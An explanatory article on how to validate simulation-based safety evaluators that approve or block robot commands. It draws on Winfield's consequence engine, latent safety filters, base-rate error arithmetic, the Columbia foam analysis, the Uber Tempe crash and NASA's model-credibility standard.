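# Validating a simulation-based safety evaluator before it controls a robot's actions

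## What does a simulation-based safety evaluator do before a robot moves?

Before a robot's motors receive a command, a part of its software called the simulation-based safety evaluator simulates the proposed action and assesses whether it would cause harm. A rule called the gate then allows or blocks the command based on the result. If the gate blocks the command, the robot performs a fallback action such as stopping or retreating.

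Robots that work near people mostly rely on cruder protection than simulation. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) list low speed, flashing lights, alarms and proximity sensors that stop the robot, and they point out that safety then depends largely on the human's intelligence. Engineers can also program a response to each hazard at design time, but they have to anticipate every one. An evaluator that simulates the robot's current situation could, in principle, catch a danger that nobody anticipated. Whether it should control the robot's actions depends on how well the simulation matches the world.

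### One command through the loop

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has to fetch a mug. A person sits at the bench with one hand resting on it, 6 cm from the arm's direct path to the mug.

The loop starts with an estimate of the present state. Joint sensors give the arm's angles and speeds, cameras give the positions of the mug and the hand, and the software copies this into a simulator. The simulator then runs each candidate action from that same starting state: reach straight at full speed, reach straight at half speed, lift the gripper in an arc over the hand, or hold still. Each run covers the next two seconds, the evaluator's horizon. The simulator also needs a model of the person, and this example uses a crude one that assumes the hand doesn't move.

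Each run produces a predicted trajectory, which the evaluator tests against a definition of harm, such as "some part of the arm comes within 10 cm of the hand". Both straight reaches fail, because halving the speed doesn't change the path. (A definition that included speed might have let the slow one pass.) The arc passes because it clears the hand by 18 cm, and holding still also passes. A score then ranks the passing actions by how much they advance the task. The arc ranks highest, so the gate releases it to the motors. If the controller had proposed only the straight reach, the gate would have blocked it and the arm would have taken its fallback action, which must itself be safe. The loop runs again a fraction of a second later from a new estimate, because the hand may have moved.

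### The consequence engine

The early form of this design is the "consequence engine" of the roboticist Alan Winfield. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, proposed a robot that carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings and tries out its next possible actions there. He put this machinery outside the main control loop. The ordinary controller can run the robot without it, and the simulation works in parallel as a "safety governor" that strikes out options. Blum and colleagues later built a version for a small wheeled robot that had to cross a corridor among five others, with these modules:

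| Module | What it does | In the case of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Object Tracker-Localizer | Locates the robot and the objects around it, and sets the simulator's starting state | Places the arm, the mug and the hand |
| Internal model | Simulates each candidate action with a model of the robot, a model of the world and a copy of the robot's own controller | Plays out the straight reaches, the arc and holding still |
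| Action Evaluator | Tests each predicted trajectory against the definition of harm | Applies the 10 cm rule |
| Safety Logic | Combines the result with the action's value for the task into one number | Marks down the straight reaches |
| Action Selection | Picks the action with the best number | Chooses the arc |

Winfield's original version has a single Consequence Evaluator in place of the Action Evaluator and the Safety Logic. It returns every action that passed, and the controller chooses among them. Both versions include a copy of the controller so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would, for instance by swerving when its simulated sensors detect a wall.

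In the corridor, harm meant another robot coming closer than 0.22 m. The loop ran about twice a second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could simulate about 300 seconds of motion. The robots moved at no more than about 0.1 m/s, and Blum and colleagues estimated that a robot needed to look roughly 10 seconds ahead to have a chance of getting out of the way. The evaluator could therefore test about 30 candidate actions per cycle. In trials on real robots, a robot that simulated its actions first spent far less of its time within 0.22 m of another robot than one that only reacted to its sensors.

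Even with more computing power, a very long horizon would not have been useful. Prediction errors grow with time, and if the simulation runs far enough ahead, nearly every action ends in some danger, which would leave the robot unable to act. Blum and colleagues therefore varied the horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe prediction they lengthened it by half, and after a dangerous one they shortened it by a fifth and immediately reran the simulation. The same action could fail at 12 seconds and pass at 9.6, so a "safe" verdict is hard to interpret without its horizon.

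Sometimes every available action is dangerous. In the corridor experiment, the Safety Logic penalised dangerous actions by about a hundred times more than any task value, which in practice rules them out as long as a safe action exists. If none exists, every action receives the same penalty, and the robot takes whichever one makes the most progress toward the goal. Winfield had suggested grading the danger instead, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, so that the robot could take the least unsafe option. He also proposed grading the outcome for people separately from the outcome for the robot. In his example, a person is walking toward a hole. Standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the person, while stepping into the person's way causes a low-speed collision that scores 4 for both. Under a rule that puts the human first, the robot steps into the person's way.

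### Rehearsal in a digital twin

*CoEnv* (2026) applies the same idea to whole robot programs. Its software uses images from several depth cameras to build a digital twin, a physics simulation matched to one particular workbench with two or three robot arms. A coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) writes a program for the arms, runs it in the twin, reads the exact positions and contacts, and revises the program until it succeeds, for up to ten rounds.

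Before a motion goes from the twin to the hardware, the software runs a further check. It fills in the path between the joint positions recorded in simulation and computes the volume each arm sweeps along that path. It allows the motion only if no two of these volumes intersect. Otherwise, it discards the motion and plans again.

CoEnv's programs completed their tasks in 35 of 50 real trials, so passing in the twin did not guarantee success on the real robots. CoEnv identifies remaining errors in object positions as a main source of failure. No two arms collided in 100 deployed trajectories, half of them from a comparison system that used the same twin. This is encouraging for avoiding collisions between arms, but it doesn't show that the robots would avoid a hand resting on the table, because the twin covers only static scenes and the robots replay the approved path without correcting it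 as they go. The researchers kept barriers, emergency stops and human supervision in place throughout.

### When the simulator is learned

CoEnv and the consequence engine both use physics simulators, which compute each next state from explicit equations, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state and a is the action. Anyone can inspect the quantities that make up the state. For example, if the evaluator predicts that the gripper will pass 6 cm from the hand, an engineer can check the prediction by measuring the distance.

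Some hazards can't be described well with equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Equations for this task would have to model the soft bag, its loose contents and the gripper together, so they used a world model, which is a simulator learned from recordings. Their latent safety filter has an encoder that compresses camera images and joint readings into a latent state z. A transition model predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ₊₁, from the current one and a proposed action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people had labelled safe or failed, gives a negative number when the latent state looks like a failure. The training set for the bag task held 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 1,000 random motions and 150 demonstrations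 of deliberately spilling the sweets.

The classifier alone raises the alarm too late, when the sweets are already on the table. The filter therefore also learns a safety value V, which measures whether failure is still avoidable. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, write it as

V(z) = sup over policies of [ inf over future times of ℓ ]

In words: follow the best possible evasive behaviour from here, and record the worst moment along the way. If even that worst moment stays above zero, the robot can still escape. If V is negative, failure will come whatever the robot does. The learning algorithm works with an equivalent step-by-step form,

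V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent state that follows action a. In one simulated task a robot disturbed two standing blocks. The classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Along with V the filter learns a safety policy, which picks the action that keeps V as high as possible and serves as the fallback. The gate is then a switching rule:

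- execute the task action, if V(ẑₜ₊₁) > ε
- execute the safety policy's action, otherwise

The world model predicts the state the robot would be in one step from now if it took the proposed action. If the value of that state exceeds the threshold ε, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the safety policy takes over. In theory, ε should be 0. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm, explaining that practitioners often choose a positive value to allow for numerical errors and delays.

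An approval under this rule means something different from an approval by the consequence engine. The real arm ran the check 15 times a second, so the run-time simulation covers only the next fifteenth of a second, and V accounts for everything after that. If the filter approves the first instant of the straight reach past the hand, it has predicted that the arm could still stay safe afterwards, but not whether the rest of the reach is safe.

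V is also harder to interpret than a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that when the failure signal comes from a classifier, the learned values saturate and jump, so a value of 0.3 can't be converted to centimetres. When a world model's predictions are random, V averages over the possible next states and can hide a rare bad outcome. Nakamura and colleagues mention a worst-case version as an alternative. The encoder can also lose information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) points out that if a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter must treat the same action alike in both, so no threshold can make it right about both.

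On the real arm, a controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter still worked on bags of a different colour but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer bag with different contents, probably because the transition model's training data didn't include their dynamics. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal guarantees because the world model, the classifier and V may each be wrong. V also fits only one definition of failure, so a new constraint requires recomputing it. *AnySafe* (2025) loosens that restriction by training the filter on many different constraints, each given as an image of the situation to avoid.

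### The claim behind a "safe" verdict

For either kind of simulator, an approval is a claim that taking a given action from a given state will keep the robot out of the harmful set over horizon H, with error probability at most e. The harmful set contains every state that meets the definition of harm, such as all those in which the arm is within 10 cm of the hand. The claim can be tested only if every part of it is specified.

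Mootz and colleagues define this precisely for filters with a backup policy, their term for the fallback. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, avoids every failure state for H steps and leaves the robot somewhere it can safely remain indefinitely. An action is a hazard if it takes the robot out of the recoverable states. They set the filter's threshold so that it accepts a hazard with probability at most δ. This bound holds if the hazards used to set the threshold are statistically interchangeable with those the robot meets later.

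The evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false approval is an unsafe action that it judges safe, as when it approves the arc and the person then lifts their hand to reach for the mug. A false refusal is a safe action that it judges unsafe, as when the cameras place the hand 10 cm too high and the evaluator rejects an arc that would have cleared it easily. Winfield attributes such errors to faulty perception, a simulator that departs from reality, and a horizon so short that the simulation ends before the robot reaches the hazard.

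He also argued that neither error leaves the robot less safe than it would be with no evaluator at all. A false refusal only makes it more cautious than necessary, and a false approval lets through an action the controller would have taken anyway. This holds if the controller was acceptably safe to begin with, but not once designers rely on the evaluator to let the robot move faster or closer to people than they would otherwise allow. Refusing an action can also cause harm, as in Winfield's own example of the person and the hole, where the person gets hurt if the evaluator refuses the collision.

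"Error probability" is also ambiguous, because the same errors give different rates depending on the denominator. Nakamura and colleagues tested a filter on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter wrongly called 0.3% of all states safe. That is about 1.4% of the truly unsafe states and about 0.4% of the states the filter called safe. Mootz and colleagues bound errors as a share of hazards, which is the same kind of rate as the 1.4%. The person at the bench would rather know what share of approvals are wrong, which also depends on how often the controller proposes something dangerous.

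### Verification and validation

The simulation gap, which roboticists also call the reality gap, is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real robot and its surroundings do. Verification and validation are separate checks relevant to this gap. Verification checks whether the software correctly computes the intended model, and validation checks whether that model matches reality closely enough for a stated use. NAFEMS, an engineering-simulation association, describes verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. For the arm, verification would catch a programming error in the equations of motion. Validation would compare the gripper's simulated path with its real path when it carries a full mug.

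The definition of validation includes the model's stated use. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), teaching material from the American engineering society ASME, gives the example of a traffic model, which should be tested against data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning. By the same reasoning, trials on an empty bench do little to validate a simulator meant to evaluate a robot's reach past a person's hand.

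*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google in which every block of commands must pass a simulated run in a digital twin before any hardware moves. The simulator rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. It had earlier approved a protocol that pipetted at the bottom of each well. On the real robot, dense dye settled there unmixed, and for three of the four dyes each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of the intended 2. The simulator tracks volumes, tips, geometry and time but doesn't model how liquids mix, so it could miss this error even if its code had no bugs.

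## What can go wrong when a robot acts on an unvalidated simulator?

An evaluator built on an unvalidated simulator will approve some harmful actions and refuse some harmless ones, and nobody knows in advance how often it will make either mistake. When the simulator at Google approved a flawed pipetting protocol, the result was some badly diluted dye. The same kind of mistake can injure a person who is within the robot's reach.

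### The costs of each error

A false approval lets an unsafe command reach the motors. The damage depends on the robot's mass and speed, what it is holding, and whether anything else stops it in time. If the evaluator wrongly allows the arm to pass over a person's hand on the bench, a slow, empty gripper may bruise it, but one carrying boiling water may burn it. Many false approvals do no harm because the person happens to move away. The robot's logs then record an approved action that ended well, which looks like evidence that the evaluator works.

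A false refusal triggers the fallback action when nothing was wrong. Usually this only wastes time. If the evaluator refuses every path to the mug, the arm stalls until someone intervenes. The harm is greater when stopping is itself dangerous. An arm that freezes halfway through pouring keeps pouring, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. On a road, a needless stop endangers whoever is behind, whatever triggers it. The robotaxi company Zoox gave its own account of such a case in a filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In April 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it.

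False refusals also frustrate the people who work with the robot. An operator who has to restart the arm twenty times a shift and finds nothing wrong each time has a good reason to loosen the threshold or switch the evaluator off. Either change can let through dangerous actions that the evaluator would have blocked.

Designers can usually trade one error for the other. If they widened the arm's 10 cm rule to 20 cm, the evaluator would catch more dangerous reaches, but it would also refuse the arc that clears the hand by 18 cm. The right setting depends on how the costs compare. Let p be the probability that an action is unsafe, C_A the cost of a false approval and C_R the cost of a false refusal. Approving the action has an expected cost of p × C_A, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_R. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

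p > C_R / (C_A + C_R)

If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the gate should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. This rule only helps if the simulator's estimate of that chance is accurate to that level, which nobody has checked for an unvalidated simulator.

### What "95% accurate" means for an operator

Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and the evaluator misjudges 5% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones. It refuses 95 of the unsafe actions and approves 5. It also refuses 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 refusals, or 16%, are of unsafe actions. Of its 9,410 approvals, 5 are wrong, or about 1 in 1,900.

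This evaluator is right 9,500 times out of 10,000, so its maker can truthfully call it 95% accurate. An operator who hears that figure might expect 95% of refusals to be justified, but five out of six are needless. The operator might also expect 5% of approved actions to be unsafe, which is about a hundred times the actual rate. Accuracy is also a poor way to rank evaluators here, because one that approved everything would be 99% accurate and would let all 100 unsafe actions through.

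What the operator experiences depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the controller proposes something unsafe. In every row below, the evaluator errs on 5% of each kind of action:

| Unsafe actions per 10,000 proposed | Refusals | Share of refusals that are justified | Unsafe actions approved | Share of approvals that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 in 19,000 |
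| 100 | 590 | 16% | 5 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 50 | 1 in 170 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 250 | 1 in 20 |

The last row shows how the misunderstanding can arise. Unsafe actions are rare in normal work, so engineers may fill half of a test set with them to get enough examples. On that test set, 95% of refusals are justified. When the same evaluator is used at a workbench where 1 action in 100 is unsafe, the share drops to 16%, although the evaluator has not changed.

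At two decisions a second, the rate of the loop in the corridor experiment, 10,000 decisions take less than an hour and a half. In that time, the operator would see an average of about six needless refusals a minute, and five unsafe commands would reach the motors. The errors would come in clusters, because successive decisions start from almost the same state. A camera error that places the hand too high may last several seconds and cause a run of refusals. The five false approvals might likewise all occur during one misjudged reach.

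The evaluator may still be worth having. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, and each false refusal counts as one unit of loss, the 100 unsafe actions would produce a loss of 100,000 units without an evaluator. With it, the 5 false approvals and 495 false refusals produce a loss of 5 × 1,000 + 495 = 5,495 units. But this assumes that operators tolerate the refusals and that nothing else around the robot changes.

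### When an approval replaces another safeguard

Winfield's argument that an evaluator can't leave a robot less safe fails once a company relaxes speed limits, barriers or supervision because of it. How much relaxation cancels the benefit depends on the expected number of injuries, which is a product of three factors:

injuries = unsafe actions proposed × share the evaluator approves × chance that an unsafe action injures someone

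This example uses the same 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, with invented injury figures. At first there is no evaluator. The arm moves slowly behind a light barrier, a sensor that stops it when someone reaches in, and 1 unsafe action in 200 injures a person. That gives 100 × 1/200 = 0.5 expected injuries. Adding the evaluator, which misses 5 of the unsafe actions, reduces this to 5 × 1/200 = 0.025. The company then removes the barrier and quadruples the arm's speed because it relies on the evaluator to catch mistakes. Now 1 unsafe action in 5 injures someone, which gives 5 × 1/5 = 1 expected injury, twice as many as before the evaluator was added. The evaluator still blocks 95% of unsafe actions, which divides the risk by 20, so relaxing other safeguards outweighs the benefit if it makes an unsafe action more than 20 times as likely to injure someone.

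Even this calculation is too favourable, because changing the speed also affects the other two factors. At four times the speed, the arm has 16 times the kinetic energy and needs more room to stop, so some of the 9,900 safe actions become unsafe. The 5% error rate may also rise, since engineers measured it on slower motions.

The multiplication is also correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If the controller and the evaluator use the same cameras, neither will detect a hand that the cameras miss, and the evaluator will tend to approve the unsafe actions that the controller proposes as a result. Such an evaluator is a poor substitute for a light barrier, which has its own sensor and fails for other reasons, so it can still stop the arm when the camera data is wrong.

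### The foam analysis for Columbia

In a well-documented spaceflight case, people relied on a model outside its validity domain to make a safety decision. No robot acted on the prediction, and there was no automatic gate between the model and the outcome.

In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. With the shuttle already in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage would endanger its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, describes how they turned to a model called Crater. It estimates how deeply a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

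p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam, and V is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface. V\* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Engineers derived the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. Before this flight, they normally used it to decide whether small debris, usually ice, threatened the shuttle at launch.

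The tests behind Crater used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces, because nobody believed that such debris could hit the shuttle. The foam that struck Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test piece. The Board lists the limits next to the values for the flight, converted here to metric units:

| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia |
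|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | up to 49 cm³ | about 20,000 cm³ |
| Diameter | 1–5 cm | 15 cm |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 16–48 kg/m³ | 38 kg/m³ |
| Velocity | up to 247 m/s | about 213 m/s |

Three of the five quantities lie well inside the range, so checking only shape, density and speed would have raised no concern. The formula also gives an answer for a block of any size. For a block seven times larger in every direction, it predicts a hole seven times deeper, but no experiment had shown whether that proportion holds for debris so much larger than the test pieces.

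Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which implied that hot gas might reach the aluminium underneath during re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than appeared, so they regarded it as "conservative". The equation also leaves out the denser, stronger lower layer of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin. The engineer who ran the analysis had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he didn't consult the more experienced team in California that had handled these analyses until then.

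The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, which Crater doesn't cover, so the analysts used a similar algorithm that had been calibrated in 1984 with small ice projectiles. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and one of the foam's possible paths hit the front edge at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody ran another analysis of the panels. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, which might have shown whether the foam had penetrated it, but managers declined to request them.

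Columbia broke up during re-entry and its crew died. According to the Board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, foam had breached the front edge of the left wing.

Crater's raw output was alarming, and an automatic gate that used it directly would have blocked the return. The engineers replaced that output with a milder one, based on an error pattern they knew only from pieces 400 times smaller. A designer could build the same mistake into a robot by taking a simulator's usual overestimate of contact forces in tests with light objects and subtracting it from every prediction, including predictions about heavy objects that nobody has tested. According to Zang, Barth and colleagues in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, NASA responded to the accident by starting work on a standard for models and simulations in 2005.

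### A path prediction in Tempe

In March 2018, a prediction controlled a vehicle's motion, with a fatal result. An automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

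Uber's software was simpler than the evaluators described so far. It predicted a path for every object it detected and compared these paths with the car's planned route. If none crossed the route, the car continued, so a prediction of "no conflict" worked as an approval. Each prediction depended on how the software classified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It had no built-in prediction that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, but it could extrapolate such a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software restarted its prediction without using the object's earlier positions.

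The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. It didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

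By then the car could avoid her only by braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software confirm the hazard or the human operator take over, but the software didn't alert the operator during it. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed not to brake hard when it couldn't prevent a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had weakened its emergency response to limit the harm from false refusals, and after four seconds of false approvals that was the only response that still applied.

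The gap in the model was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it.

The NTSB named the operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show, and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom needs intervention. This tendency can evidently weaken supervision without anyone deciding to relax it, and the NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter it.

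Uber had also deliberately removed other safeguards. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Both changes left the car more dependent on its software's predictions, though Uber made neither out of confidence in them. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before impact.

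Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with the second operator and the Volvo's braking restored. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the finding applies only to the lower speed.

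## What exactly has to be validated, and how strict must the test be?

In the Tempe crash, the car's radar worked, but the software mispredicted where the woman would go. A robot's evaluator can likewise fail because one part is wrong, even if the others are good. Engineers therefore have to validate each part of the safety claim and the verdict the parts produce together. How strict the tests must be depends on how much the gate relies on the verdict and how badly a wrong verdict can hurt someone.

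### Five links in one verdict

When the evaluator approves the arc over the person's hand, it predicts a clearance of 18 cm against a limit of 10 cm. The approval depends on five links, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold:

| Link | What goes wrong | Result at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | The cameras place the hand 9 cm too low. | The arm clears the real hand by 9 cm. |
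| Robot dynamics | Engineers tuned the simulator with an empty gripper. On the way back the arm carries a full mug, lags behind its commands and cuts the top off the arc. | The gripper passes 9 cm above the hand. |
| Behaviour of people and objects | The simulator assumes a still hand, but the person raises it by 10 cm to turn a page. | The clearance shrinks to 8 cm. |
| Definition of harm | The mug holds boiling water, and the 10 cm rule doesn't cover spills. | The arm clears the hand by exactly 18 cm, and water splashes onto it. |
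| Delay between simulation and execution | The arm is already moving at 0.5 m/s, and 0.2 seconds pass between the camera image and the new command. | The arm starts its 45-degree climb 10 cm too late and clears the hand by 8 cm. |

Comparing the simulator with reality won't reveal a wrong definition of harm. In the boiling water example, the simulator predicts every position correctly. Engineers have to check the definition separately, by listing the ways the arm could injure someone and asking whether the rule covers each one.

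Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, classified 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Most try to reduce it, chiefly by making traffic scenes, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The others can't show whether, for example, more realistic camera images also made the simulated car behave more like the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that reducing a discrepancy doesn't by itself establish that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Because the robot's actions will depend on the evaluator's verdict, engineers also have to compare that verdict with reality.

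### Why validated parts don't make a validated whole

Suppose four teams each validate one link of the arm's evaluator and find that the link's error changes the clearance by no more than 3 cm. The arc has 8 cm to spare, so no single error can use up the margin, but together the four can remove 12 cm. Independent errors would seldom all reduce the clearance at once, but these aren't fully independent, because at higher speed the arm lags further behind its commands and also travels further during the delay. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about industrial simulations built from several suppliers' models, where acceptable errors in the parts can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole.

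Parts of a simulated scene can also affect each other. Engineers might validate a model of hand movement on recordings of people working alone, and a model of the arm on an empty bench. When the real arm swings over a real hand, the person may flinch upward, which neither set of tests could have shown. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, list such coupling effects as a threat to validity, in addition to errors in the individual models.

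Another danger is that one part feeds another with conditions for which nobody has validated it. Braun and colleagues propose catching this with design contracts, an idea from software engineering. A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of conditions under which a model is valid, and the guarantee G states how accurate it is there. The intended use gets a contract of its own, (A_use, G_use), and the combined contract of all the models must satisfy

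A ⊇ A_use and G ⊆ G_use

The models must be valid under every condition the use includes, and their guarantee must be at least as strict as the use requires. If the arm's dynamics model is valid for loads up to 0.5 kg and the job includes a 0.8 kg jug, the check fails, however accurate the model is at 0.5 kg. The check covers only what someone has written into the contracts, so it won't catch the flinch if nobody thought of it.

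Engineers therefore have to test the assembled evaluator as well. NASA (2026), in the handbook to its simulation standard, recommends assessing each model individually and then the linked whole. In its telescope example, a thermal model passes temperatures to a structural model, which passes deformations to an optical model, so information flows only one way. Testing the parts separately is less informative at the bench, where the arm's motion changes what the person does and the person's movement changes what the evaluator approves.

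Testing only the whole system isn't enough either, because errors can cancel. If the cameras place the hand 3 cm too high and the simulator places the gripper 3 cm too high, the predicted clearance is correct. If someone then recalibrates the cameras, the evaluator will overestimate every clearance by 3 cm.

Barbedienne and colleagues suggest checking most carefully the parts whose errors most affect the output that matters. The simplest measure of this effect is the local sensitivity, S = ∂y/∂λ, where y is the output and λ is one of the model's inputs. Engineers can estimate it by changing each input slightly in turn and rerunning the simulation, which takes p + 1 runs for p inputs. For the arm, y is the clearance. A 1 cm error in the hand's height changes it by 1 cm, and an extra 0.1 seconds of delay on the 45-degree climb reduces it by 5 cm. If misjudging the load by 100 g reduces it by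 only 0.2 cm, the team should focus on measuring the delay rather than the load.

The result holds only near the conditions of those runs and covers only the simulator's inputs. A simulator that assumes a motionless hand has no input for the hand's speed, so this analysis would never show that hand movement matters most.

### Where the simulator is valid

Braun and colleagues define a validity domain as the operating conditions under which a model is "sufficiently valid". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) distinguishes this domain from the model's limits, the wider range in which the software still produces results. Crater produced a result for the foam that struck Columbia because its limits extended far beyond its validity domain.

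In the standard, each set of conditions in which the simulation matched reality is a validation point, and the validity domain is the region that encloses all these points. This region can include combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose engineers test the empty gripper at up to 1 m/s and a full mug at up to 0.3 m/s. If they define the domain as "loads up to 0.5 kg, speeds up to 1 m/s", they include a full mug at full speed, where the arm's lag is probably worst. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Five conditions with three settings each require 3⁵ = 243 tests, before any repeats. A team that can't run them all has to narrow the domain or justify why the untested combinations should behave like their neighbours.

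Each output can also have its own domain. The arm's simulator may predict the gripper's path well at every speed up to 0.5 m/s and still be useless for contact forces. If engineers later define harm by force instead of distance, they can't reuse the old domain.

The domain must also cover conditions that the simulator doesn't represent. The arm's simulator has no variable for the colour of the person's sleeve, but a dark sleeve on a dark bench may cause errors in the camera data and therefore in the verdict.

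Engineers also have to decide in advance what counts as a match. NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty ranges of the simulated and measured results overlap, but this is easier to meet when the measurements are imprecise. If the simulator predicts a clearance of 18 ± 1 cm and a crude sensor measures 15 ± 3 cm, the ranges overlap. If a better sensor measures 15 ± 0.5 cm, they don't, even though the simulator is no worse. NASA requires projects to record their own validation criteria. For the arm, these should specify both the largest acceptable error and how precise the measurement must be.

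### Influence and consequence

NASA's standard bases its strictness on two ratings. Influence describes how much a decision relies on the simulation, and consequence describes how bad the result of a wrong decision could be. Each has five levels:

| Influence of the simulation | I: Negligible | II: Minor (first aid) | III: Moderate (minor injury) | IV: Significant (severe injury) | V: Catastrophic (permanent disability or death) |
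|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| 4: Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| 3: Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| 2: Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| 1: Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

Simulations in a red box are clear candidates for the full standard. For those in a yellow box, managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether to apply it. For those in a green box, there is no pressing reason to apply it.

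Influence is "controlling" when the simulation is the only information behind a decision, and it drops as evidence from the real system accumulates. An arm's years of safe operation don't lower the influence here, because they show how the arm behaves in general, while the gate uses only the simulated run to decide on a particular reach. An evaluator that decides alone therefore belongs in the top row. Its box is yellow if the arm is moving a slow, empty gripper that could at worst cause a bruise, and red if the arm is carrying a mug of boiling water.

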